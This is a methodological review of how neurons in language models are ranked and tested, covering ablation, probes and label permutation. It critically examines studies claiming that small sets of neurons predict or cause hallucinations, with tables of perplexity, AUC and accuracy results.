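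When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons in nine of the models by the difference in activation between the languages, the Chinese and English neurons each passed in seven models. The results under the first rule are therefore not enough to conclude that these models process Chinese in a separate set of neurons and English throughout the network. English had passed in only five of the 17 models under that rule, so its result must have changed in at least two of the nine. Wu and colleagues describe the asymmetry as reversed, but equal counts show only that it disappeared.

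The first rule estimates a neuron's influence on the output, while the second measures only its activity. The neurons with the most influence on English output may perform general functions that Chinese output also depends on. In Llama-3.1-70B, ablating the English neurons chosen by the first rule hurt performance in Chinese more than in English, though the difference was not significant.

Other rules for finding language neurons count how often each neuron is active in each language. If "active" means a positive activation, these rules miss a neuron whose activation is typically −0.5 in French and −2 in English, because neither value counts as active. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* avoids this by measuring how much a neuron's activation distributions in different languages overlap.

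### Repeatable rankings that fail a causal test

Researchers often trust a ranking if it is similar across different samples of text. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared this repeatability with the results of ablation. Their "neurons" are the output rows of all the weight matrices in a model's blocks, including those in attention. They used seven rules to rank these neurons in five models of 1 to 12 billion parameters.

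Three of the rules use attribution: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network), and the average of the two rankings. Three others use weight size, mean activation, or both weights and typical inputs (Wanda). The seventh ranks rows at random. For each rule, Eswar and colleagues masked the 30% of rows it ranked least important and measured perplexity on held-out text. They then did the same with the 30% it ranked most important. With a good ranking, perplexity should rise only a little in the first case and a lot in the second.

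The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before masking. Repeatability is the rank correlation between scores from 8 text samples and scores from 128. The 8 samples are among the 128, which raises all the correlations somewhat.

| Ranking rule | Repeatability | Perplexity, least important masked | Perplexity, most important masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
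| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Average of the two attribution rules | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

The two most repeatable rules did far worse than the attribution rules at finding rows the model doesn't need. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Masking the rows that mean activation ranked least important raised the model's perplexity slightly above that level.

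The last column is hard to interpret because even random masking destroys the model. Eswar and colleagues summarise each rule by the difference between the two perplexities, which mostly reflects this last column. Mean activation scores better than LRP on that measure in Llama-3.2-3B (498,834 against 125,716), yet masking the least important rows raised perplexity to 89,751 under mean activation and only 599 under LRP.

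The attribution rules were not better in every setting. In Gemma-3-12B, masking the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while masking 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. At 20%, masking by mean activation made the model unusable, while masking by integrated gradients raised perplexity only to 70.8.

#### Layers or rows

Layer-matched random controls mask as many rows in each layer as the ranking rule does, but pick them at random. They show how much of the rule's success comes from its choice of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, random rows matched to the LRP selection gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from LRP's own rows, so LRP's large advantage over unrestricted random masking came from its choice of layers. For integrated gradients, the matched control gave 1,301, compared with 98 for the real selection, so the choice of rows within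 layers mattered.

Eswar and colleagues also used the rules to find rows linked to refusing harmful requests, and measured how many such requests the edited model refused. With the rows LRP selected in Llama-3.1-8B, refusal rates ranged from 50% to 93% across five categories of harm. With layer-matched random rows, the average rates ranged from 0.3% to 27%. The selected rows produced higher refusal rates than every control, so the choice of layers alone does not explain the effect.

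Each category had only three random sets, so a Monte Carlo p-value could not fall below 1/4. Eswar and colleagues also chose the best of 36 settings for the LRP rows and reused it for the matched controls. However, a random rule with its own choice of setting reached only 5% to 38%. Rows chosen by mean activation changed refusal in the wrong direction in every category.

LRP and integrated gradients both passed this behavioural test in several categories, but their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard overlap of only 3% to 6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, LRP favoured late layers and integrated gradients favoured early ones. A study that used only one of these rules could have reported that refusal depends on late layers, or on early ones, with good held-out results either way.

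### Separating a ranking from the probe that judges it

Earlier research on language-model neurons often used the same probe to rank them and to judge the ranking. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict linguistic properties from a model's activations, counting each dimension of a layer's output as a neuron. They ranked the neurons by the probe's weights, then set all but 20% of the neurons to zero and tested the probe again. When it predicted parts of speech from BERT's activations, its accuracy was 90% with the top 20% of neurons, 28% with a random 20% and 17% with the bottom 20%.

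These results mainly show which neurons the classifier had learned to rely on. Durrani and colleagues also tuned the classifier to produce this pattern, choosing its penalties partly to maximise the gap between the top and bottom neurons. For a more complex set of grammatical tags, a random 20% of neurons gave 71% accuracy, close to the 75% from the top neurons.

Retraining the probe on the selected neurons alone is a fairer test, but a good probe may still do well with badly chosen neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe by testing every ranking with every probe. They used two probes and seven rankings: three ranking methods, the reverse of each, and a random order. With the same probe, a useful ranking should do better than the random one, and its reverse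 should do worse.

This comparison covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT. The rankings mostly came out in the expected order for each probe. But in about half the combinations, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. A researcher who tested each ranking only with its own probe could therefore have preferred the worse ranking.

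Antverg and Belinkov next tested whether the model used the selected neurons by shifting their values towards those typical of another label, such as feminine instead of masculine. Ranking by the difference in mean activation was usually the weakest method in the probe tests but had the largest effect here. They conclude that this ranking tends to find neurons the model uses. However, the comparison favours it because the size of each shift depends on the same difference in means, so the neurons it selected moved furthest. A fairer test would give every set of neurons the same total shift.

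### Corrupting the labels to test a metric

The measure used to match neurons to concepts can also determine the result. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a description such as "pets" fits a neuron. They took correct labels for which inputs contain the concept and corrupted them in two ways. One test removed half the positive labels at random, as if the description were too specific, and the other doubled their number by adding random ones, as if it were too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both tests.

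The table shows how often selected measures did so, as an average percentage of neurons in vision and language models.

| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Jaccard overlap of active inputs and labelled inputs | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Share of the most activating inputs that contain the concept | 98.7 | 0.0 |

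Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, Jaccard overlap, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, and a neuron's activation is 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others. If half the labels are missing, the mean activation is still 1 on labelled inputs and rises only to 0.0005 on unlabelled ones, so the difference in means hardly changes. The Jaccard overlap, however, falls from 1 to 0.5.

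Researchers also rank neurons by the difference in means, often divided by the neuron's typical spread. This measures how selective a neuron is, not how much it influences the output. If half the prompts show the behaviour, as in many neuron studies, mislabelling half of those as not showing it would lower the difference from 1 to 0.67. But a neuron's response to a balanced set of prompts is weak evidence of how it responds to ordinary text, where the behaviour may be rare.

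The last measure in the table corresponds to the common practice of looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most. This measure cannot detect a description that is too general. The Tamil study described earlier used a similar rule, based on each neuron's top 20 tokens. Under that rule, a neuron that responds only to one Tamil suffix would count as selective for Tamil script.

Passing both tests does not make a measure accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they already knew to score how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88. Jaccard overlap scored 0.81, only slightly higher than precision, which scored 0.80 despite having failed the missing-labels test.

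### Applying the rule to an unrelated contrast

A researcher can find out what a ranking rule favours by applying it to a contrast unrelated to the behaviour, with the same number and format of prompts and a contrast of similar strength. If the two selected sets of neurons share a property, such as their layers or response shapes, the rule may have produced it. For number neurons, the researcher could rank neurons by linear correlation with a letter's position in the alphabet. If the neurons selected this way also all had steady responses, the steady responses of the number neurons would not be evidence about how models represent number.

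Unlike shuffled labels, an unrelated contrast contains real effects. The neurons it selects respond consistently to something, so the researcher can compare their properties on held-out prompts. The control resembles Li and Subramani's comparison of neurons selected for different tasks, but it can test any property of a set of neurons, not only the damage from ablation.

In the model with variances of 9, 1 and 1, scores for two unrelated contrasts would have a correlation of 9/11, or 0.82, entirely because of $b_i$. Subtracting one set from the other removes $b_i$ and raises the correlation with $e_i$ from 0.30 to 0.50, although it adds the second contrast's effects and noise. Subtracting the average of ten unrelated contrasts would raise the correlation to 0.67, close to the 0.71 for scores without $b_i$.

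In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) selected the five neurons per layer with the highest attribution scores on each of about 10 million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Seventeen neurons appeared in this selection on more than 20% of prompts. If every neuron in a layer were equally likely to be selected, each would appear on 0.035% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues removed these "always on" neurons from the groups they linked to particular behaviours, but left them active when testing whether a group could work without the other neurons in its layers.

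*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) computes attribution scores on a control dataset as well as on questions about culture. Wu and colleagues compared the most selective neurons for real concepts with a null based on pseudo-concepts, and several real concepts fell below that null on held-out data.

A single unrelated contrast may share neurons with the behaviour by chance, so using several is better. If each counts as one draw from the null distribution, the researcher needs at least 19 to reach p = 0.05. The contrasts should also differ, because 19 versions of the same task would mostly repeat one result.

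### Comparing rules and limiting the claim

Comparing several ranking rules shows which conclusions depend on the choice of rule. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), which counts single dimensions of attention heads as neurons, ranked them by the effect of ablation and by information gain. In four of five models, the best neuron by ablation had an AUC of at least 0.969, compared with averages of 0.65 to 0.75 for random neurons. But in three models the top neuron differed between the two rules, and in one of those the two neurons were in different heads. The results support the claim that a single neuron can carry the signal, but not the claim that one particular neuron is responsible.

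Agreement between two rules is more convincing when they use different information, because two rules that both favour active neurons could agree for that reason alone. Shilov and colleagues compared their gradient-based scores with the results of an earlier study that identified arithmetic neurons by the directions of their output weights. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of that study's 28 neurons for addition and 14 of its 15 for weekdays. A random choice of 40 would include fewer than 0.1 addition neurons on average.

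Averaged rankings still need controls. In Eswar and colleagues' study, averaging LRP's ranks with those of integrated gradients lowered the perplexity after masking from 830 to 66. When they shuffled the integrated gradients ranks before averaging, perplexity still fell to 119. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on information from integrated gradients.

Before ranking any neurons, the researcher can also write down what the rule favours and leave those properties out of the claim.

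| Ranking rule | What it favours | Claim it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation with a quantity | Responses that rise or fall steadily | Neurons represent the quantity with steady responses |
| Unstandardised difference in means | Neurons with large activations | Neurons for the behaviour are unusually active |
| Top five neurons in each layer | Equal numbers from every layer | The behaviour is spread evenly across layers |
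| Classifier with an L1 penalty | One neuron from a correlated group | Only a few neurons carry the information |

A researcher making one of these claims needs a ranking rule that does not favour the claimed property. To study the shape of number responses, for example, the researcher could present each number in several prompts, fit a separate mean for each number, and rank neurons by how much of their variance these means explain. This rule treats rising, bell-shaped and single-number responses alike, so it does not determine which shape is most common among the selected neurons.

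## How the claim about hallucination neurons fared under controls

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons are enough to predict when it hallucinates, and that changing these neurons' activity changes its behavior. Other teams soon tested the result with their own controls.

A reader could take three claims from the original paper: that the neurons predict hallucinations, that they help cause them, and that they are the only neurons that do. To test prediction, researchers can compare the selected neurons with random ones on new questions, or shuffle the labels and repeat the selection. To test causation, they have to intervene on both the selected neurons and random ones. Uniqueness is harder to establish because it requires evidence that no other set of neurons would do as well.

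### How Gao and colleagues found the neurons

Gao and colleagues scored each neuron by its share of the MLP's output, using the formula given at the start for their classifier's input. They call this score CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". The name comes from *ReLU$^2$ Wins* (2024), a paper on making models cheaper to run by skipping neurons that contribute little. *Sparsing Law* (2024) describes CETT as the relative error from skipping a set $D$ of such neurons:

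$$\text{CETT}(D) = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{i \in D} a_i\, w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} \big\rVert}{\lVert \text{MLP}(x) \rVert}$$

In *ReLU$^2$ Wins*, skipping about 70% of one model's neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2. Gao and colleagues applied the CETT formula to one neuron at a time. Their score is never negative, so it measures how much a neuron contributes but not whether the neuron pushes the model towards a right or a wrong answer.

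To get clear examples, they sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each response, they averaged the scores separately over the tokens that stated the answer and over all other tokens. The classifier had to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, which makes it less likely to select neurons that are active in any answer, whether right or wrong.

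The selected neurons are those to which the L1-penalised classifier gave positive weights, about 160 in Mistral-7B and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This criterion favours sets of neurons that the model can lose without getting worse at TriviaQA, so good TriviaQA performance after suppression is not independent evidence that the neurons are specific to hallucination.

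### Predicting errors

As a control, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On TriviaQA, the classifier for Mistral-7B was right 78.4% of the time with the selected neurons and 61.7% with random ones. The selected neurons did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across six models and four datasets. Several of these datasets differ from the one used for selection, so the winner's curse cannot explain the advantage.

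The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented entities, where the selected neurons scored 43.1% and random ones 50.6%. Gao and colleagues don't say how many random sets they drew or how much the results varied, and with about nine neurons per set the variation could be large. This makes the 7.5-point gap hard to interpret, but 43.1% is a poor score even without the comparison. In Mistral-7B, random neurons scored 80.9% on the same kind of question and the selected ones 91.1%, so much of the high score did not depend on the selection.

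#### Repeating the selection with shuffled labels

Most of these studies lack a label permutation test, but two of the follow-ups include one. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues looked for neurons that predict errors in the references that Qwen2.5-32B writes from memory. They fitted a separate classifier for each part of a reference, such as its title or authors, and refitted it on 20 random half-samples of the data. They kept the neurons with positive weights that the classifier selected in more than 60% of these fits, which left 30 to 224 of 1.77 million neurons for each part. When they repeated the procedure with permuted labels, no neuron passed the 60% threshold. This is good evidence that the neurons are related to errors, although Chen and colleagues don't say how many permutations they ran.

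*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports the other test. It covers 60 classifiers, one for each combination of five models, six domains and two prompt styles. For each one, Vaddi and Vaddi shuffled the labels 20 times and retrained the L1-penalised classifier each time, so each shuffle selected its own neurons. In 57 of the 60 cases, the classifier trained on the real labels beat all 20 trained on shuffled labels.

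They report those 57 p-values as zero, but the smallest possible p-value with 20 permutations is 1/21, or 0.0476. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction requires 57 equal p-values out of 60 to be at most 0.05 × 57/60, or 0.0475, so none of the 60 results would pass with the correct formula. One more permutation per classifier would have been enough, provided the real classifiers beat that one too. The overall evidence is still strong, because 57 classifiers beat all 20 permutations and only about three would be expected to do so by chance.

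#### Moving to other kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi then tested each classifier on the other domains. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains (chance is 0.5). They conclude that different domains have different hallucination neurons.

But the domains also differ in format, including open trivia questions, multiple-choice legal questions, sentiment labels for financial news and judgements about whether code is vulnerable. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer as a hallucination. If a model says "vulnerable" too often, most of its errors will be on safe code, so a classifier can predict errors just by recognising safe code. Such a classifier would be useless for trivia, even if the model had a general signal for making things up.

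Classifiers transferred better between datasets of similar questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B separately on TriviaQA, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). The classifiers had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.87 when tested on the other two datasets. Both studies can be right if the neurons carry a signal shared across factual questions that doesn't extend to tasks such as labelling sentiment.

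Cavus and colleagues also say that their detection results exceed the original ones on two datasets, but they compare AUCs minus 0.5 with the original study's differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons, and these measures are not equivalent. On TriviaQA, their classifier for Gemma 3 4B had a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 76.9% in the original study. Cavus and colleagues didn't test random neurons as predictors.

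#### Random sets of increasing size

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested how the advantage of selection depends on the number of neurons. They measured activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, and ranked neurons by how much their mean contributions differed between prompts that led to right and wrong answers. They selected neurons using one dataset of facts and trained classifiers with those neurons on two others.

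The control compared selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average random set at every size in all three models, but their advantage shrank as the sets grew. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, selection helped for sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, but not at any size in Qwen.

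With several thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better than selected ones. On the dataset used for selection, the selected neurons had cross-validated AUCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in the three models, while 50 uniform random draws averaged 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. This is probably because the top-ranked neurons repeat much of the same information, while random neurons are more varied. The lowest-ranked neurons had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.52, so a researcher who used only them as a control would have concluded that the selection was essential.

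Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar pattern in four models answering medical questions. They drew all their neurons from the layer that predicted errors best. The top-ranked neurons predicted errors better than random ones in sets of fewer than about 50, but the two performed equally well in sets of around 300. With 500 random neurons, the AUC was at most 0.011 below the highest AUC of any of their classifiers. They conclude that the signal is spread across many neurons.

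Part of this result may simply reflect differences in error rate among the four datasets that Vankadaru and colleagues pooled. PMC-LLaMA, for example, was wrong on 75% of the questions in one dataset and 7% in another. The table compares their best classifiers with a hypothetical one that uses only the dataset each question came from. Its performance can be calculated from the published error counts.

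| Model | AUC from knowing the dataset | Best AUC reported | AUC with 500 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The datasets have different formats, so a classifier could probably tell them apart using a few hundred neurons of any kind. For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, this could explain nearly all of the random neurons' performance. The results for Llama are more convincing because its classifiers also worked well within each dataset, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.97. Comparing selected and random neurons within each dataset would remove the problem.

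### Causing errors

To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors between 0 and 3. They measured over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a user when the model should correct, question or refuse, but did not measure hallucination directly. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones.

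The original study reports no random-neuron control for its compliance tests. Tripling the activations of any neurons may push a model outside its normal range and make it less careful, so the trend alone does not show that these particular neurons control compliance. The follow-up studies discussed here measured whether answers were correct and did not repeat the compliance tests, so they cannot directly confirm or refute the original result.

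Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected neurons in three models and tested them on 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). Scaling random neurons had an effect of about zero. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, so an average effect of more than about 0.6 points is unlikely. However, Vaddi and Vaddi count all neurons with non-zero weights as hallucination neurons, including those that are more active when the model is right. If they scaled both kinds, the effects could have partly cancelled out. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights.

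Vankadaru and colleagues also found little effect. Intervening on the selected neurons changed the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). They compared targeted interventions with controls on the same questions in 16 combinations of model and dataset, and none of the differences was significant after correction. Some of these tests were weak because fewer than 50 of the held-out answers were hallucinations.

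#### Two studies that report an effect

Cavus et al. and Chen et al. both report that suppressing the selected neurons had a causal effect. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | No intervention | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
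| Qwen2.5-32B, authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

The first two rows come from Cavus and colleagues. Their random neurons match the selected ones in number and layer. They don't state the scaling factor for the random column, but presumably they set these neurons to zero, as they did the selected ones. If so, suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4. That leaves an effect of 1.0 point, or five questions in 500.

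In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8, so most of the 2.7-point difference comes from the random neurons. If a random set can move accuracy by 1.8 points, an effect of 0.9 is unremarkable. Cavus and colleagues give no measure of spread for the random-neuron results, so readers cannot tell how unusual either result is.

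They conclude that the effects go beyond the random baseline, but their p-values (below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma) are only for suppression versus no suppression. They report no test of the selected neurons against random ones. The p-value for MedGemma is surprisingly low. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five questions in 500, and even five changes in the same direction would give an exact p-value of 0.06. The 0.026 may come from an approximation that is unreliable for so few changes, or from pooling five runs, which could count the same question several times.

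The direction of the effect is a bigger problem for the causal claim. If the neurons promote hallucination, suppressing them should make the model more accurate, but accuracy fell in both models. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered MedGemma's accuracy, to 46.7%. General damage to the model would lower accuracy in both cases. Like Vaddi and Vaddi, Cavus and colleagues included neurons with negative weights, and suppressing those could also lower accuracy.

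The citation results fit the causal claim better. Suppressing the neurons selected for titles raised title accuracy by 6.5 points, and suppressing those selected for authors raised author accuracy by 6.2 points. For years and venues, though, accuracy fell below the level without intervention.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that ablating the selected neurons did better than ablating random ones on four of the five parts (p = 0.062). This comparison makes the benefit look larger than it is, because ablating random neurons lowered accuracy on every part, by as much as 16.4 points for titles. The selected neurons are 22.9 points ahead of random ones on titles, but ablating them raised the model's accuracy by only 6.5 points. Chen and colleagues also report only one row of random results for five selected sets of very different sizes, so it cannot match all of them in size.

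The sample is also small, at about 100 references per condition. Suppressing the neurons selected for DOIs, the codes that identify publications, lowered accuracy on years by 5.8 points, a drop nearly as large as the gains for titles and authors. The improvements may be real, but they are not clearly larger than the side effects.

Amplification had larger effects. Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced title accuracy to 4.7%, but also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. This looks more like general damage than a specific effect on titles, and Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

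### Other neurons that work as well

An L1 penalty is a poor tool for finding out whether neurons are unique. Suppose two neurons have identical scores on every prompt, so that the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2 = c$. If neither weight has the opposite sign to $c$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\big(|w_1| + |w_2|\big) = \lambda |c|$$

however the weight is divided. When the scores are nearly identical, a slight chance advantage in the training data can give one neuron all the weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is smallest when the two neurons share the weight equally. An L2-penalised classifier therefore keeps both neurons, but it also keeps nearly all the others.

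The L1 penalty also favours neurons with large scores. If one neuron's score is always half another's, it needs twice the weight to have the same influence and so incurs twice the penalty. Gao and colleagues do not describe putting the scores on a common scale. If they did not, their selected set may contain neurons with unusually large scores. This could affect another of their findings, that fine-tuning turned these neurons' weight vectors less than those of other neurons, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. A fair comparison would use neurons with similar weight norms.

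Cavus and colleagues tested for these problems in Gemma 3 4B. Of 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selected set, and the highest correlation was 0.97. At 0.7, two neurons share about half their variance, so not all of these neurons are close substitutes.

They also repeated the selection on five resamples of the training data. The average Jaccard overlap between the resulting sets was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six, which is far more than chance, but several of the named neurons would still have changed with a second sample of prompts. When they ranked neurons with an L2 penalty instead, the top of the ranking included only one of the ten neurons selected for TriviaQA, two of the eight for BioASQ and none of the four for NQ-Open.

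The sets selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons. Cavus and colleagues report a hypergeometric p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which assumes uniform draws from the whole model. The overlap would be convincing even if the classifier only ever picked from the same 1,000 neurons, because the chance of sharing at least four would be less than one in a million. The single neuron shared by TriviaQA and NQ-Open is much weaker evidence, since the same restriction would raise its p-value from 0.0001 to about 0.04.

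The neurons selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open predicted errors on BioASQ with an AUC of 0.81. Disjoint sets of neurons can therefore carry much of the same information. Vankadaru and colleagues similarly found that classifiers based on CETT and on a simpler measure of activation performed almost equally well, although the top 50 neurons under the two scores had only one to four in common.

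Gao and colleagues found so few neurons partly because they used a strong penalty. Vankadaru and colleagues used an L1 penalty within a single layer and kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, and the resulting classifiers did about as well as those using 500 random neurons. Gao and colleagues' result shows that a small set of neurons is enough to predict many errors, but not that the information is confined to that set.

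Chen and colleagues' procedure handles correlated neurons better. It adds a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, so similar neurons are more likely to be selected together, and the 60% rule removes neurons that appear in too few fits. But the rule can also miss redundant neurons. If three interchangeable neurons each appeared in a different third of the fits, the rule would remove all three, even though the group predicted errors in every fit.

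Cavus and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a stricter control that intervenes on unselected neurons highly correlated with the selected ones. If intervening on these neurons had the same effect, the selected neurons would be interchangeable members of a larger group. An easier test of prediction would be to remove the selected neurons from the candidates and repeat the selection. If the second set predicted errors as well as the first, the first could not be the only place where the model carries that information.
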